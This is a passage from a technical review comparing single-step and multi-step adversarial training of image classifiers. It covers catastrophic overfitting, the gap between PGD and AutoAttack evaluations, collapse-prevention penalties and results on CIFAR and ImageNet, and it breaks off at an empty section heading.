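| Dataset and training | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Fall from PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LIET | 56.69 | 55.97 | 49.99 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10, averaged PGD | 55.05 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 3.68 |
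| CIFAR-100, LIET | 32.64 | 32.44 | 26.64 | 5.80 |
| CIFAR-100, averaged PGD | 32.31 | 31.90 | 26.90 | 5.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LIET | 26.64 | 26.52 | 19.88 | 6.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, averaged PGD | 26.38 | 26.15 | 19.77 | 6.38 |

LIET leads under PGD-50 on all three datasets, but under AutoAttack it leads only on Tiny-ImageNet. The reversal is clearest on CIFAR-10, where LIET's 1.80-point lead under PGD-50 is about 12 standard errors, judging by the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100, its lead under PGD-50 and its deficit under AutoAttack are each only about two standard errors, so the order is uncertain under either attack.

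A longer PGD attack would probably not have changed the result. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 50 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.72 points for LIET and 0.88 points for averaged PGD. The PGD attack had nearly stopped finding new adversarial examples on both networks, although AutoAttack found many more.

The choice of attack affects the broader claim that single-step methods can surpass multi-step training even more:

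| Fast methods that score above averaged PGD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under PGD-50 | 7 of 19 | 2 of 19 | 4 of 18 |
| Under AutoAttack | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 1 of 18 |

When the test attack changed from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, all 19 fast methods lost more points than averaged PGD on CIFAR-10, as did 15 of the 19 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, PGD-50 evidently misses more adversarial examples on single-step networks than on PGD-trained ones. This is surprising, since a network trained against PGD might be expected to do especially well on the PGD-50 test and so lose more under AutoAttack.

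LIET's gradients may still be useful to an attacker. If the four attacks behave on LIET as they do on Pan's networks, the two APGD attacks account for nearly all of the fall, and both use gradients. In that case, the gradients still lead to damaging inputs, but ordinary PGD with cross-entropy finds fewer of them. Confirming this would require separate results for each attack, but the benchmark gives only the combined score.

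The attack can also change which single-step method looks best. On CIFAR-10, Pan's later method and NuAT both scored 54.63% under PGD-50, 1.34 points below LIET. But under AutoAttack, Pan's method beat LIET by 0.46 points and NuAT beat it by 0.11.

The effect is much larger for SSAT, which, as de Jorge and colleagues describe it, tests a few points along the RS-FGSM direction and uses them to choose the perturbation's length. In the benchmark, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack. It scored 5.15 points higher than plain PGD training under PGD-50, but at least 6 points lower under AutoAttack. Its standard deviation under AutoAttack was only 1.55 points, so one bad run doesn't explain the fall.

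One bad run probably explains the results for ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be linear near each image. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, ELLE averaged 47.19% accuracy under PGD-50 (standard deviation 8.82 points) and 32.46% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.27 points). If two runs were equally robust and the third collapsed, these figures imply that the collapsed run scored about 37% under PGD-50 but only about 3% under AutoAttack.

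### Collapsed networks that look robust

When plain FGSM training collapsed in Pan's experiments, accuracy against PGD-3, an attack with three steps of 2/255, rose to 86%. In the epoch of the collapse, the same network's accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5%. A study that tested with PGD-3 would have reported a large improvement just as the network lost its robustness.

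Pan suggests that a collapsed network's outputs can become so extreme that the loss is almost flat around an image, so a short attack stalls while a longer one eventually reaches the boundary where the answer changes. The training attack and a PGD attack also diverged in direction. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse and was close to zero afterwards. By then the training attack had almost no effect, so the network was in practice training on clean images.

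Even 50 steps can leave a collapsed network looking partly robust. Pan trained the later method four times without its safeguard against collapse, and two runs collapsed:

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, seed 1 | 92.58% | 25.62% | 7.57% |
| Collapsed, seed 2 | 92.37% | 24.61% | 7.48% |
| With the safeguard, seed 1 | 80.62% | 54.43% | 50.40% |
| With the safeguard, seed 2 | 79.35% | 54.52% | 50.61% |

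PGD-50 overstated the collapsed networks' robust accuracy by at least 17 points and the healthy networks' by about 4. The high clean accuracy is another warning sign, because adversarial training at 8/255 normally reduces accuracy on unaltered images much more.

These collapsed networks passed checkpoint selection, which used PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. In one related case, the selected checkpoint scored 43.2% on those images but about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy against FGSM was high, but the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions was only 0.055, so checking the cosine would have revealed the problem. In another run, PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images was 59.2% and the cosine was a healthy 0.854, but accuracy under PGD-50 on the test set had fallen to about 25.6%. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the held-out distribution, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact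 that the network never trained on those images, so the cause remains unclear.

### AutoAttack at larger budgets

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used AutoAttack to check whether GradAlign's robustness came from gradient masking. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign's robust accuracy was 47.58% under PGD-50-10 and 44.54% under AutoAttack. This 3.04-point drop is close to the two to three points that Croce and Hein had found for many networks at this budget. GradAlign also stayed ahead of RS-FGSM, though its lead shrank from 2.48 points under PGD-50-10 to 1.74 under AutoAttack.

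At 16/255, GradAlign's robust accuracy fell from 28.88% to 20.56%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe this as the same tendency, but the relative drop is 29%, compared with 6% at 8/255. PGD-based comparisons therefore become less reliable as the perturbation budget grows, at least for single-step networks.

De Jorge and colleagues found the same pattern at eight budgets. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50-10 and then AutoAttack, followed by the loss as a share of the PGD-50-10 figure:

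| Budget | N-FGSM | Share lost | GradAlign | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.43 / 78.99 | 0.6% | 79.16 / 79.09 | 0.1% |
| 4/255 | 67.09 / 66.06 | 1.5% | 67.13 / 65.65 | 2.2% |
| 6/255 | 56.62 / 53.94 | 4.7% | 56.27 / 53.99 | 4.1% |
| 8/255 | 48.12 / 44.36 | 7.8% | 48.14 / 44.11 | 8.4% |
| 10/255 | 41.56 / 36.73 | 11.6% | 40.75 / 35.72 | 12.3% |
| 12/255 | 36.43 / 30.45 | 16.4% | 34.51 / 28.66 | 17.0% |
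| 14/255 | 32.11 / 25.08 | 21.9% | 30.36 / 22.93 | 24.5% |
| 16/255 | 27.67 / 19.00 | 31.3% | 26.64 / 18.40 | 30.9% |

The two methods still appear about equally robust under AutoAttack, because it lowers their accuracy by similar amounts. Plain FGSM can also work at small perturbation budgets. At 6/255, it scored 54.00% under AutoAttack, practically the same as N-FGSM and GradAlign.

These results can't show whether the gap to multi-step training changes under AutoAttack. De Jorge and colleagues ran AutoAttack on networks trained with FGSM, GradAlign and N-FGSM, but neither they nor Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran it on a PGD-trained network. Larger accuracy losses at larger perturbation budgets might be normal for every kind of adversarial training, or they might be worse for single-step training, which would make the true gap wider than the published one.

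At 8/255, the benchmark suggests that PGD-trained networks lose less of their accuracy under AutoAttack than single-step networks do. On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD lost 6.8% of its PGD-50 accuracy, compared with 10.0% for N-FGSM and 9.2% for GradAlign. Both single-step methods lost more in the benchmark than in the two earlier studies. Its longer training and heavy label smoothing may have contributed, so the losses aren't directly comparable between studies.

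At 16/255, PGD-10 training probably keeps its lead over N-FGSM under AutoAttack, though a rough calculation leaves the size of that lead uncertain. Under PGD-50-10, PGD-10 scored 32.22%, which was 4.55 points ahead of N-FGSM. If AutoAttack removed 31.3% of PGD-10's score, the same share that N-FGSM lost, PGD-10 would reach 22.1% and lead by 3.1 points. If PGD-10 lost only about two-thirds as large a share as N-FGSM, as averaged PGD did in the benchmark, it would reach 25.4% and lead by 6.4 points. AutoAttack would have to remove 38% of PGD-10's score for N-FGSM to come within one point.

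### What AutoAttack can miss

AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because its fixed set of four attacks may miss some adversarial examples. An adaptive attack, designed for one particular defence, may find them, and Athalye and colleagues broke defences with attacks of this kind. Exact verification can prove robustness on a small MNIST network, but the CIFAR-10 networks in these comparisons are too large for it.

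Researchers often check a defence for five signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described, such as single-step attacks working better than iterative ones. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs don't cover every case, so their absence doesn't show that a defence is sound. They mainly consider defences that add random noise inside the network, but the same problem arises in single-step training. PGD works far better than FGSM on a collapsed network, so the network passes the check that compares single-step and iterative attacks.

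The benchmark also includes a second strong attack, CR, which relaxes the constraint on the perturbation during the search. CR gave nearly the same results as AutoAttack for most methods, and averaged PGD also scored higher than LIET under CR on CIFAR-10, by 0.58 points. But the two attacks can give quite different results when training has failed. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored 17.66% under CR and 14.41% under AutoAttack. For ELLE on CIFAR-10, the mean and spread suggest that the collapsed run scored about 25% under CR and about 3% under AutoAttack.

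Pan's comparison of which images each network still classifies correctly can also help detect collapse. A collapsed network's rank correlation was 0.386, compared with 0.82 for healthy networks. But a high correlation is weak evidence that a network has no hidden adversarial examples, since ranking the images by their difficulty without any attack already gives 0.79.

The remaining uncertainty matters most when results are very close. Replacing PGD-50 with AutoAttack shifted the comparison between LIET and averaged PGD by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10. If a stronger attack shifted it by just another half point, the two would be equal or the present gap would double, depending on the direction. A stronger attack is much less likely to remove a gap of five or ten points between networks that show no signs of collapse.

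### A minimum test protocol

The number of test images limits how small a gap a study can detect. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error from the choice of images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 50% accuracy on 1,000 test images, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. On 10,000 images, it extends about one point.

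Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. If they disagree on about 9% of images, as Pan's rank correlation implies, the standard error of the difference is about 0.95 points on 1,000 images. The 1,000 images that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used are therefore enough to detect the large gaps caused by collapse, but not to show reliably whether two methods are within one point of each other.

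A credible comparison between single-step and multi-step training needs at least the following:

1. Run AutoAttack on both networks at the same budget, and report a long PGD attack as well. If one network falls much further than the other between the two tests, try an adaptive attack on it.
2. Use the full test set, and give the sampling error of the difference between the networks.
3. Train each method with several seeds, and report every run. Pan's four runs without the safeguard averaged 29.1% under AutoAttack, but two scored above 50% and two scored below 8%, so the average describes none of them.
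4. Test both the final checkpoint and the one selected on held-out images. On a long schedule, de Jorge and colleagues' N-FGSM networks ended at 36.56% under PGD-50-10, although their best checkpoints reached 48.48%. The final checkpoint shows how much a method depends on stopping at the right time, and AutoAttack on the selected checkpoint can catch a collapse that the selection rule missed.
5. Compute the attack's gradients in single precision, even if training used half precision. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this because rounding errors in half-precision gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.
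6. Check that averaged networks use suitable normalisation statistics, the stored averages that some layers use to rescale their inputs. Pan found that averaged weights with outdated statistics performed no better than chance, and recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images before testing. Without this step, a robust network can look like a failed one.

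## Whether later single-step methods close the gap at large budgets

Since 2022, researchers have found several ways to stop single-step training from collapsing at 12/255 and 16/255, but these methods have not matched PGD-10. When both were trained with the same recipe on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack, even the best of these methods stayed two to four percentage points behind.

Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 budget sweep ran AutoAttack on a PGD-trained network. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, did so for PreAct ResNet-18, with the usual 30 epochs and three seeds:

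| Budget | N-FGSM | PGD-10 | Gap | Gap as a share of PGD-10's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.81% | 46.95% | 2.14 | 4.6% |
| 12/255 | 30.56% | 33.55% | 2.99 | 8.9% |
| 14/255 | 25.22% | 28.62% | 3.40 | 11.9% |
| 16/255 | 20.59% | 24.77% | 4.18 | 16.9% |
| 18/255 | 16.63% | 21.30% | 4.67 | 21.9% |

The gap also grows with the budget under AutoAttack, both in percentage points and relative to PGD-10's accuracy. The comparison isn't meaningful beyond 18/255. At 20/255, PGD-10 averaged 13.55%, compared with the 10% a network scores by giving the same answer for every CIFAR-10 image. The standard deviation was 7.11 points, so at least one of the PGD-10 runs probably failed.

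### Three ways to prevent collapse

ELLE, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed, has the same aim as GradAlign but avoids computing the gradient of a gradient. It draws two random points x_a and x_b in the box around a training image and a third point between them, x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is the weighted average of its values at the other two points. ELLE penalises the squared error:

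$$\Big(L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,L(x_a)-\alpha\,L(x_b)\Big)^2$$

For the toy loss d − d²/10, quadrupling the distance multiplies this error by sixteen. Between d = 0 and d = 2, the loss at the midpoint is 0.9 and the average of the two ends is 0.8, so the error is 0.1. Between d = 0 and d = 8, the midpoint loss is 2.4 and the average is still 0.8, so the error is 1.6. A variant called ELLE-A keeps the penalty low until the error rises more than two standard deviations above its past average, then switches the penalty to full strength and lets it decay. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* had already combined a linearity penalty with a scaled step size in 2022.

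AAER, the method introduced in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024), uses a different warning sign, the presence of training images on which the attack's gradient step lowers the loss instead of raising it. In an RS-FGSM run at 16/255, there were a few such images before the collapse. Their number rose 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse and peaked in the next epoch at about 66 times the earlier level. Leaving these images out of training only delayed the collapse. AAER therefore adds a penalty that grows with their share of the batch, with how much the step lowers their loss, and with how much more the network's outputs change on them than on normal images. The penalty adds about 2% to training time.

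The third approach penalizes outlier weights. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, which an attacker has trained to respond to a hidden trigger. In their account, the single-step perturbation carries a faint pattern specific to the correct class, and the network learns to classify by this pattern instead of by the image. They found that collapsed networks had some weights far from the average size in their layer, so they added a penalty on these outliers. At a budget of 16/255, all three runs with the penalty stayed stable, while all three without it collapsed.

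### Results with and without a PGD-10 control

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. Each PGD-10 row comes from the same study as the rows above it, and a dash marks a missing figure. The bound in the last group is a change to the loss, described below.

| Study | Training | Clean, 12/255 | AutoAttack, 12/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | ELLE | – | 27.13 | 59.73 | 18.28 |
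| | ELLE-A | – | 28.17 | 59.21 | 18.03 |
| | N-FGSM + ELLE-A | – | 30.61 | 61.21 | 20.48 |
| | PGD-10 | – | 33.55 | 59.64 | 24.77 |
| Lin and colleagues | RS-FGSM + AAER | 74.40 | 26.75 | 64.56 | 17.03 |
| | N-FGSM + AAER | 71.15 | 30.76 | 61.84 | 20.18 |
| | PGD-10 | 72.37 | 33.30 | 67.20 | 22.29 |
| Zhao and colleagues (backdoor account) | FGSM-PGI + weight penalty | – | – | 65.33 | 22.21 |
| | PGD-10 | – | – | – | – |
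| You and Lee | RS-FGSM + bound | 78.11 | 29.68 | 76.21 | 17.06 |
| | PGD-10 | 73.35 | 34.81 | 67.69 | 24.48 |
| | PGD-10 + bound | 72.71 | 36.16 | 67.38 | 25.18 |

The penalties help most where the underlying method collapses. RS-FGSM has no robustness at 16/255, and AAER raises it to 17.03%, which closes about three-quarters of the 22.29-point gap to PGD-10. N-FGSM doesn't collapse at this budget on CIFAR-10, so there is much less to recover. ELLE-A raises its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.05 points at 12/255 and lowers it by 0.11 points at 16/255. AAER adds 0.44 and 1.12 points at the same budgets, and the second gain is smaller than the 1.81-point standard deviation across N-FGSM runs.

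The papers' claims are mostly consistent with this. Lin and colleagues say AAER eliminates collapse, and treat PGD-10 as a reference for ideal performance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say their penalty helps close the gap. Neither group claims that their method matches multi-step training at 12/255 or 16/255.

N-FGSM with AAER appears to come closest to matching PGD-10 in Lin and colleagues' results, with gaps of 2.54 points at 12/255 and 2.11 at 16/255, but their PGD-10 baseline at 16/255 is weak. Under AutoAttack, that baseline is about 2.5 points less robust than Abad Rocamora and colleagues', although both studies trained the same type of network for 30 epochs and their PGD-10 networks both scored 46.95% at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is also 7.6 points higher, as would happen with a weaker training attack. N-FGSM with AAER would trail the stronger baseline by 4.6 points.

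The size of the gap also depends on the test attack. At 16/255, N-FGSM with AAER trailed PGD-10 training by only 1.14 points under PGD-50-10, but by nearly twice as much under AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-100, the same method came within 0.88 points of PGD-10's AutoAttack accuracy at 12/255 and within 0.58 points at 16/255. Both gaps are under one point, but a one-point margin is generous when PGD-10 itself reached only 15.61% and 10.93%. At 16/255, the single-step network was also 5.6 points less accurate on clean images. The PGD-10 baseline is doubtful on this dataset too, since it scored 15.01% under PGD-50-10 at 16/255, compared with 16.59% in the 2022 sweep.

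Adding a penalty to N-FGSM helps most on SVHN. At 12/255, the ELLE-A penalty raised N-FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy from 21.18% to 26.35%, which cut the gap to PGD-10 from 11.8 points to 6.6. N-FGSM alone scored barely more than a network that gives the same answer for every image.

The weight penalty has the best single-step result in the table at 16/255, with 22.21% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.33% on clean images. An earlier method from the same group, which keeps the network's outputs on clean and altered images consistent, reached 22.40% under AutoAttack. Both methods build on a version of FGSM-PGI. Their AutoAttack scores are level with Lin and colleagues' PGD-10 network and more than two points below the other two PGD-10 networks. Zhao and colleagues compare them only with other fast methods, so the results are good evidence that these methods avoid collapse but can't establish that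 they match multi-step training. A fair PGD-10 control would also need a penalty like FGSM-PGI's.

### A bound on the loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss that training minimises. Let z be the network's outputs on the clean image and Δ the change in them that the perturbation causes. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the outputs, and its second derivative in any direction is at most ½, so

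$$L(z+\Delta)\ \le\ L(z)+\Delta\cdot\nabla L(z)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

Training minimises the right-hand side. Its last term discourages large output changes, much like the penalties in TRADES and NuAT.

The bound becomes looser as the outputs change more. If two classes have equal outputs, the loss is 0.69. If the attack then lowers the correct output by 1 and raises the other by 1, the true loss is 2.13 and the bound is 2.19. If it moves each output by 4 instead, the true loss is 8.0 and the bound is 12.7. You and Lee therefore expected the benefit to shrink at larger budgets. It did with PGD-10, where the bound added 2.06 points under AutoAttack at 4/255, 1.35 at 12/255 and 0.70 at 16/255.

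These gains also show that a better loss can strengthen the multi-step baseline, which Pan and Yao's benchmark didn't test.

With RS-FGSM, the bound raised AutoAttack accuracy by about four points at 12/255 and 16/255 but lowered it by almost five at 8/255. These results from You and Lee use the best checkpoint of each run, so the differences may partly depend on how far training got before robustness fell.

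The N-FGSM results in their appendix are probably wrong. The appendix lists N-FGSM at 34.97% under AutoAttack at 16/255, 10.5 points above PGD-10 training, while the other two studies measured 19.06% and 20.59%. At 8/255 it lists 48.98%, which is close to the 49.12% in the paper's main results under the PGD-10 attack and well above the 45.17% under AutoAttack. The appendix figures for the two versions of N-FGSM with the bound are also within 0.4 points of their PGD-10 scores. The N-FGSM rows therefore probably contain accuracies under a weaker attack, which leaves no usable AutoAttack figure for N-FGSM with the bound at large budgets.

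### Giving different images different budgets

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that collapse depends on which images receive large perturbations. They sorted each training batch into four groups by the network's confidence, then attacked one group at 16/255 and the other three at 8/255. Training stayed stable when the high-confidence images received the larger budget, but collapse became much more likely when it went to the low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified.

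Zhao and colleagues' method, distribution-aware guidance, gives each image its own training budget between 4/255 and 12/255, with larger budgets for images that the network classifies confidently. It also adjusts the labels of misclassified images so that training puts less weight on the wrong class. They tested the trained networks only at 8/255, where accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.33% under PGD-50 and 48.08% under AutoAttack. They therefore report no clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy or PGD-10 control at 12/255 or 16/255. The grouping experiment is still relevant to those budgets, because a network trained at 16/255 misclassifies more of its training images and so has more of the examples that seem to set off a collapse.

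### Two gradient steps

Training with two gradient steps (PGD-2) is a compromise between FGSM and PGD-10. In the 2020 sweep, PGD-2 with GradAlign reached 29.80% robust accuracy at 16/255, 3.4 points below PGD-10. This result was measured only under the PGD-50-10 attack, and there is no AutoAttack figure.

Lin and colleagues trained PGD-2 without a penalty and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean, 12/255 | AutoAttack, 12/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
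|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 71.30% | 30.32% | 62.96% | 19.06% | 11.0 |
| GradAlign | 74.17% | 30.05% | 60.37% | 19.60% | 36.1 |
| PGD-2 | 78.97% | 28.63% | 72.31% | 18.52% | 16.4 |
| PGD-10 | 72.37% | 33.30% | 67.20% | 22.29% | 59.1 |

PGD-2 was slightly less robust than the single-step methods but far more accurate on clean images, by more than nine points over N-FGSM at 16/255. That trade is reasonable for some uses, but it doesn't narrow the gap in robust accuracy. PGD-2 might overtake N-FGSM if it could give up some clean accuracy for robustness, for example through a longer step or stronger starting noise, but the table doesn't show how much it would gain.

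These PGD-2 runs were also stable at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 0.64 points under PGD-50-10, whereas PGD-2 had partly collapsed at this budget in both earlier sweeps. Shorter steps would explain both the stability and the high clean accuracy. PGD-2 doesn't always need a penalty to remain stable at this budget.

### Why a gap remains

The gap that remains once a method no longer collapses has two plausible explanations. The loss may still curve inside the box, so one step misses perturbations that PGD-10 finds. Or the method may flatten the loss more than robustness requires, which makes it harder for the network to fit the data.

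Some evidence favours the second explanation for penalties such as ELLE. During the first 15 epochs of a run at 8/255, a plain FGSM network had not yet collapsed even though its linearity error was ten times that of the ELLE network, so the penalty was evidently stronger than necessary at that stage. Relaxing it with ELLE-A raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.5 points at 8/255 and 1.0 at 12/255. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) likewise concludes that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent collapse but isn't necessary.

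At 16/255, ELLE-A did no better than ELLE. Too much flattening may no longer be the problem, but the two methods also become more alike at larger budgets because ELLE-A switches its penalty on more often. The range of workable penalty strengths also seems to narrow. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried seven strengths of GradAlign at 26/255, only one avoided both collapse and a network that predicts the same class for every image.

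Explicit penalties can't be the whole explanation, because N-FGSM has none and still trails PGD-10 by 4.18 points at 16/255. Its strong noise may smooth the loss in a similar way, though. A network whose loss is too smooth should also do worse on clean images, but the two studies disagree on whether N-FGSM does. At 16/255, its clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher than PGD-10's in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' experiments and 4.2 points lower in Lin and colleagues'. Most of this disagreement comes from the PGD-10 networks' clean accuracy.

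Training PGD-10 with the same penalty at 16/255 would better distinguish the two explanations. If its robust accuracy fell to the level of the single-step network with that penalty, the penalty would be responsible for the gap, but if it stayed near that of plain PGD-10, the extra steps would be responsible. Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, adding AAER to multi-step training. They found no settings that improved robustness, but they don't give the scores, so the size of any loss is unknown.

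Another test, which needs no new training, is to perturb a finished single-step network's training images with both its own single-step attack and PGD-50, then compare the losses. A much higher loss under PGD-50 would mean that the single-step attack still misses damaging perturbations. Nearly equal losses would point to excessive flattening, or to a difference in how well the two networks generalise to new images.

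### Whether large budgets matter

One objection to all these comparisons is that nobody would want the resulting networks. At 16/255, even Abad Rocamora and colleagues' PGD-10 network misclassified 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and it classified only a quarter of the images correctly under AutoAttack. A four-point difference between two such networks has little practical value.

It is also unclear how large a perturbation a classifier should have to withstand. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 24/255 or more could change what a person sees in a low-contrast image. They examined nine random images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 26/255 and found that the perturbations were visible but did not clearly change the class. The correct labels therefore probably still apply to most images at 16/255, though the sample is too small to estimate how many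 are exceptions.

The usual objection is that large budgets expose weaknesses that don't appear at 8/255. FGSM-PGI is the clearest example. Lin and colleagues searched for suitable settings at each budget and found that FGSM-PGI reached 52.86% under PGD-50-10 at 8/255, about two points above PGD-10, but only 5.19% at 12/255 and 4.16% at 16/255. FGSM-PGI also ranked above N-FGSM at 8/255, but N-FGSM kept 36.23% at 12/255.

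A method that fails at a large budget can also fail at a smaller one when other conditions change, such as longer training. RS-FGSM fails at 10/255 in short training and at 8/255 in long training. N-FGSM did not collapse in short training on SVHN at 8/255, but it did in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' 200-epoch runs.

Failure at a large budget doesn't reliably predict failure at a smaller one. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM-PGI failed at 12/255 but trained for 100 epochs at 8/255 without failing. Anyone who needs robustness only at 8/255 learns more from several long runs at that budget than from one run at 16/255.

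The objection is also much weaker at 12/255, where a PGD-10 network still classifies 72% to 73% of clean images correctly and withstands AutoAttack on about a third. FGSM-PGI has already collapsed at this budget, and N-FGSM is about three points behind PGD-10.

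## Whether the match holds on larger images, other networks and fine-tuning

Researchers usually train ImageNet networks with perturbations of up to 2/255 or 4/255, where most single-step methods don't collapse even on small images. Single-step training should therefore match multi-step training more easily on ImageNet. The best-known ImageNet results can't confirm this because they include no PGD-trained network to compare against.

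### ResNet-50 on ImageNet

Wong and colleagues compared RS-FGSM with free training on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. Free training runs each batch through the network m times in a row and uses each gradient to update both the attack and the weights. In this experiment m was 4, so each batch received four attack steps, but the result differs from a four-step PGD attack because the weights changed between steps.

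Two later studies trained the same type of network with other single-step methods. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD-50-10, in per cent:

| Study | Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | RS-FGSM | 60.90 / 43.43 | 55.45 / 30.18 | – |
| | Free training | 64.37 / 43.28 | 60.42 / 31.08 | – |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM | 61.7 / 42.1 | 56.9 / 30.6 | 51.5 / 20.6 |
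| | RS-FGSM | 59.3 / 41.1 | 55.3 / 27.8 | 36.6 / 0.1 |
| | GradAlign | 61.8 / 41.4 | 57.8 / 30.5 | 51.5 / 20.3 |
| de Jorge and colleagues | FGSM | 54.72 / 38.21 | 48.50 / 25.86 | 48.55 / 0.08 |
| | RS-FGSM | 56.29 / 36.86 | 50.81 / 25.12 | 47.67 / 16.49 |
| | N-FGSM | 54.39 / 38.07 | 47.56 / 26.28 | 47.70 / 17.12 |

RS-FGSM came within one point of free training's robust accuracy at both budgets, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5.0 points lower at 4/255. However, free training is a poor substitute for PGD as a reference, because its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 4.5 points below PGD-7's when Wong and colleagues used their accelerated recipe for both.

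The two later studies disagree about which method collapses at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that RS-FGSM collapsed after about three epochs while plain FGSM stayed robust, the reverse of what they had seen on CIFAR-10. De Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed and RS-FGSM didn't. Andriushchenko and Flammarion judged that repeating their runs with other seeds would take too much computation, and de Jorge and colleagues don't report variation between seeds. Training at 6/255 is probably close to becoming unstable, so the seed or a detail of the recipe can determine which method collapses.

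At 2/255 and 4/255, no training run collapsed, and plain FGSM was 0.7 to 2.8 points more robust than RS-FGSM in both studies. It was also more robust on CIFAR-10 at 6/255.

### Changing only the number of steps

Training a PGD baseline on ImageNet takes a lot of compute but is feasible. *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) trained a ResNet-50 with ten steps at 2/255 for 100 epochs. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) reported that training with 30 steps gave more protection than 10 against targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class. Neither experiment isolates the effect of using several steps instead of one.

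The closest thing to a controlled test is in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). They used ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with 28.6 million weights, and replaced its first layer with two small convolutional layers. They started from weights trained on clean ImageNet images, then ran 50 epochs of adversarial training at 4/255 with heavy data augmentation. The training attack was APGD, the form of PGD used in AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack on 5,000 images, accuracy was 46.4% after one-step training and 47.5% after two-step training. Clean accuracy was higher with one step, at 71.0% compared with 69.1%.

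Singh and colleagues also compared two steps with three, using longer training:

| Network | Epochs | Steps | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 1 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 2 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 2 | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 3 | 72.70% | 50.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 2 | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 3 | 75.18% | 56.28% |

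The 1.1-point gap between one step and two is just outside a one-point margin. If the two networks disagree on about 9% of images, as healthy networks do on CIFAR-10, the sampling error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so the gap is probably real but could be 50% smaller or larger. The third step added 0.70 points on ConvNeXt-T, which could be chance, and almost nothing on ConvNeXt-B, which has three times as many weights. Adding the two gains for ConvNeXt-T puts one-step training roughly 1.8 points behind three-step training, but this is only a rough estimate because the two comparisons used different training lengths.

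Other parts of the training recipe mattered more than the second step. For the same ConvNeXt-T, starting from trained weights instead of random ones added 4.6 points, heavy augmentation added 5.3, and extending training from 50 to 300 epochs added 2.0. Comparisons between separately published networks are therefore unreliable for judging the effect of the number of steps. Singh and colleagues list one ResNet-50 that reached 35.54% with one-step training and another that reached 33.18% with three steps. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, the three-step network did better, reaching 39.24% compared with 36.56% and 37.88% for two one-step networks.

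The effectiveness of a single step also depends on the network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) measured how close attacks with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps came to the strength of a 200-step attack during training. One step was consistently more effective against XCiT, a type of transformer, than against ResNet-50, and more steps brought no significant advantage on XCiT. The paper suggests that this helps to explain why XCiT responds well to adversarial training. It would also make one-step training more likely to match multi-step training on such networks, though these measurements do not compare the finished models.

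### Width, depth and activation functions

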